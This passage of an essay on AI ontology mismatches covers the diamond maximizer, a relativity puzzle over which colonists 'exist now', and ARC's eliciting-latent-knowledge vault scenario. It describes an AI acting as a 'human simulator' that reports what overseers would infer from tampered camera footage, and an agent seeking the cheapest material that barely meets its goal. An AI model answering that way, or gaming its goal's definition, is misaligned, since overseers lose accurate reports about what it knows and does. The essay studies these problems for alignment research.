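The kind of change quantum physics brings to the diamond maximizer depends on how detailed its old possibilities were. If each of them gave a definite value to every quantity of every atom, the Kochen–Specker theorem rules out a common refinement. But the agent's goal requires far less detail. The quantum state of a lump of solid matter practically fixes how many nuclei with six protons the lump contains and roughly where they are, so for amounts of diamond, as for de Blanc's temperature, the change is close to a refinement.

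Bonds are less clear-cut than nuclei. Arbital's atomic model gives each atom a list of its neighbours, so two atoms are either bonded or not. In quantum theory, a bond depends on how two atoms share their electrons, and it weakens gradually as they move apart. A jeweller would never notice the difference, but an agent that wants as much diamond as possible has a reason to look for the material that is easiest to make and still just qualifies, so it matters exactly where the line between bonded and unbonded falls.

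The classification also depends on whether the possibilities are momentary arrangements or whole histories. In the old model, a carbon atom always stays a carbon atom. In the nuclear model, half of any quantity of C-14 turns into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. No history in the old model covers a diamond slowly filling with nitrogen, so the discovery of isotopes is an expansion if the possibilities are histories, though it is only a refinement if they are arrangements.

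One commenter on Arbital's entry thinks the problem is an artefact of the diamond example, because such a simple goal tempts programmers to write down a model of the world and define diamond within it. An agent that had learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same method again after its theory of physics changed. This is a good reply as long as the method still identifies the same things. An agent that had learned about diamond from natural samples would even have a reason to accept C-13, which makes up about 1% of the carbon in them.

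If experience doesn't settle the question, the agent could ask its programmers. Arbital points out that it may have defined "programmer" in the old terms too, in which case it would find quantum fields but no programmers. The commenter's reply applies here too, since the agent could relearn what a programmer is, but asking would help only if the programmers had an answer.

### Who exists now?

In McCluskey's case, they might not have one. The AI knows where and when every colonist is born, in any reference frame, but it cannot tell which of them "exist now". McCluskey lists six ways it might resolve this.

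- It could use its own reference frame.
- It could choose a standard frame for everyone.
- It could count only people born in its past light cone, meaning that light from their birth could have reached it by now.
- It could count everyone born outside its future light cone, meaning that no signal it sends now could arrive before their birth.
- It could decide that the time of a person's birth is morally irrelevant.
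- It could decide that the programmer's principle does not serve the programmer's purposes, and guess what the programmer would have wanted instead.

McCluskey thinks that the AI would use its own frame if it simply looked for the rule most similar to the old one. The results would be strange. Suppose the colonists live 2.5 million light-years away, in a galaxy that lies in the plane of the Earth's orbit. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 km per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. By the formula for simultaneity, the moment in that galaxy that counts as "now" is 250 years later when the Earth is moving towards it than it would be for an observer at rest relative to the Sun. Six months later it is 250 years earlier. A colonist could begin to matter in spring and cease to matter in autumn. (McCluskey mentions the Earth's daily rotation, which shifts the moment by up to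 four years each way.)

Choosing a standard frame of reference would avoid this, but McCluskey finds the choice somewhat arbitrary. Cosmologists have a natural candidate, the frame in which the radiation left over from the early universe looks the same in every direction, but that does not make it morally special.

The two rules about light cones have a clearer rationale. The past light cone suits someone who thinks people are not real until one could have observed them, and the future light cone suits someone who cares whether we can still affect who is born. In this galaxy, the first rule excludes everyone born in the last 2.5 million years and the second includes everyone born in the next 2.5 million, so they differ on five million years of births.

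McCluskey would prefer the last option if the programmer would have abandoned the principle on learning about relativity, but stipulates that the programmer would have had good reason to keep some version of it. McCluskey says all six options seem somewhat counterintuitive, but does not claim that any of them is wrong. We should expect this when an old question no longer has a fixed answer. The AI has all the facts but lacks a reason to choose one rule over another.

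### Is a mismatch between two agents an awareness change?

The vault comes from a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The overseer sees the vault only through a camera, and someone might tamper with it or replace the diamond with a fake. The AI can predict what the camera will show, so in some sense it may know about the tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training the AI to report such things.

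Christiano and colleagues contrast two ways the AI could answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" As a *direct translator*, it would check what its own model has at each point in the vault and put the result into the overseer's terms. As a *human simulator*, it would work out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answer whenever the person would be right, so training on questions people can answer correctly does not distinguish between them.

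They also considered penalizing complicated ways of answering. A human simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning, so the translator might be simpler. But the translator becomes more complicated with every layer between the AI's physics and the overseer's, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields, while the human simulator stays the same size. With enough layers, the penalty favours the human simulator.

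This is a problem about refinement. *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that both models reflect the same underlying reality and that one can be mapped to the other. Christiano and colleagues also focus on unambiguous questions, which excludes cases like McCluskey's. *Implications of automated ontology identification* and its comments debate what would follow if an AI could learn the whole mapping from such questions alone. If the mapping depends on human values, as Arbital's chimpanzee example suggests, it is puzzling how the AI could have learned those values from a list of plain facts.

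Christiano and colleagues do not expect real mismatches to be as tidy as the one in the vault example. They think a deep difference over physics is a useful illustration but not very likely. An AI might instead predict events from principles of sociology that never refer to individuals, so one of its possibilities could fit many human ones. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's thinking contains nothing that a person would recognize as a concept. The four questions do not help with messy mismatches until somebody can say what the AI's possibilities are.

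Strictly speaking, none of these mismatches is an awareness change, because they are differences between two agents' state spaces at the same time. A review of Wentworth's essay draws a similar distinction between de Blanc, who writes about one agent that changes its ontology, and Wentworth, who writes about translation from a user to an AI. The four questions still apply, since they require only two state spaces, but the answers depend on which one is taken as the starting point. Going from the overseer's model to the AI's splits three places into many points, while going the other way merges them.

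The two cases also differ in practice. An agent that has changed its own model may remember why it adopted its goal. An AI was never its overseer, so it has to infer what the overseer's terms mean. But the overseer still has the old model and can answer questions about it. If the overseer learned to think in the AI's terms, that would be an awareness change in the overseer.

*ARC's first technical report* (2021), from the Alignment Research Center, named the mapping between the two models as the core difficulty. The center's next approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to. Other researchers have looked for knowledge inside language models. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models can often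 estimate whether their own answers are correct, and Burns and colleagues found, without training on labelled examples, patterns in a model's internal activity that track the truth. These results suggest that models often contain the information, but not that their concepts match ours. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents the translation as a linear function from the AI's features to the human's, so each of the AI's descriptions again has exactly one human counterpart.

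Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. A later theorem shows that some of the difficulty is unrelated to it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall, but not about sunshine, which they do not measure. In the paper's framework, every variable has a unique name that a question can use, so the problem can arise even when the developers and the AI share all their concepts.
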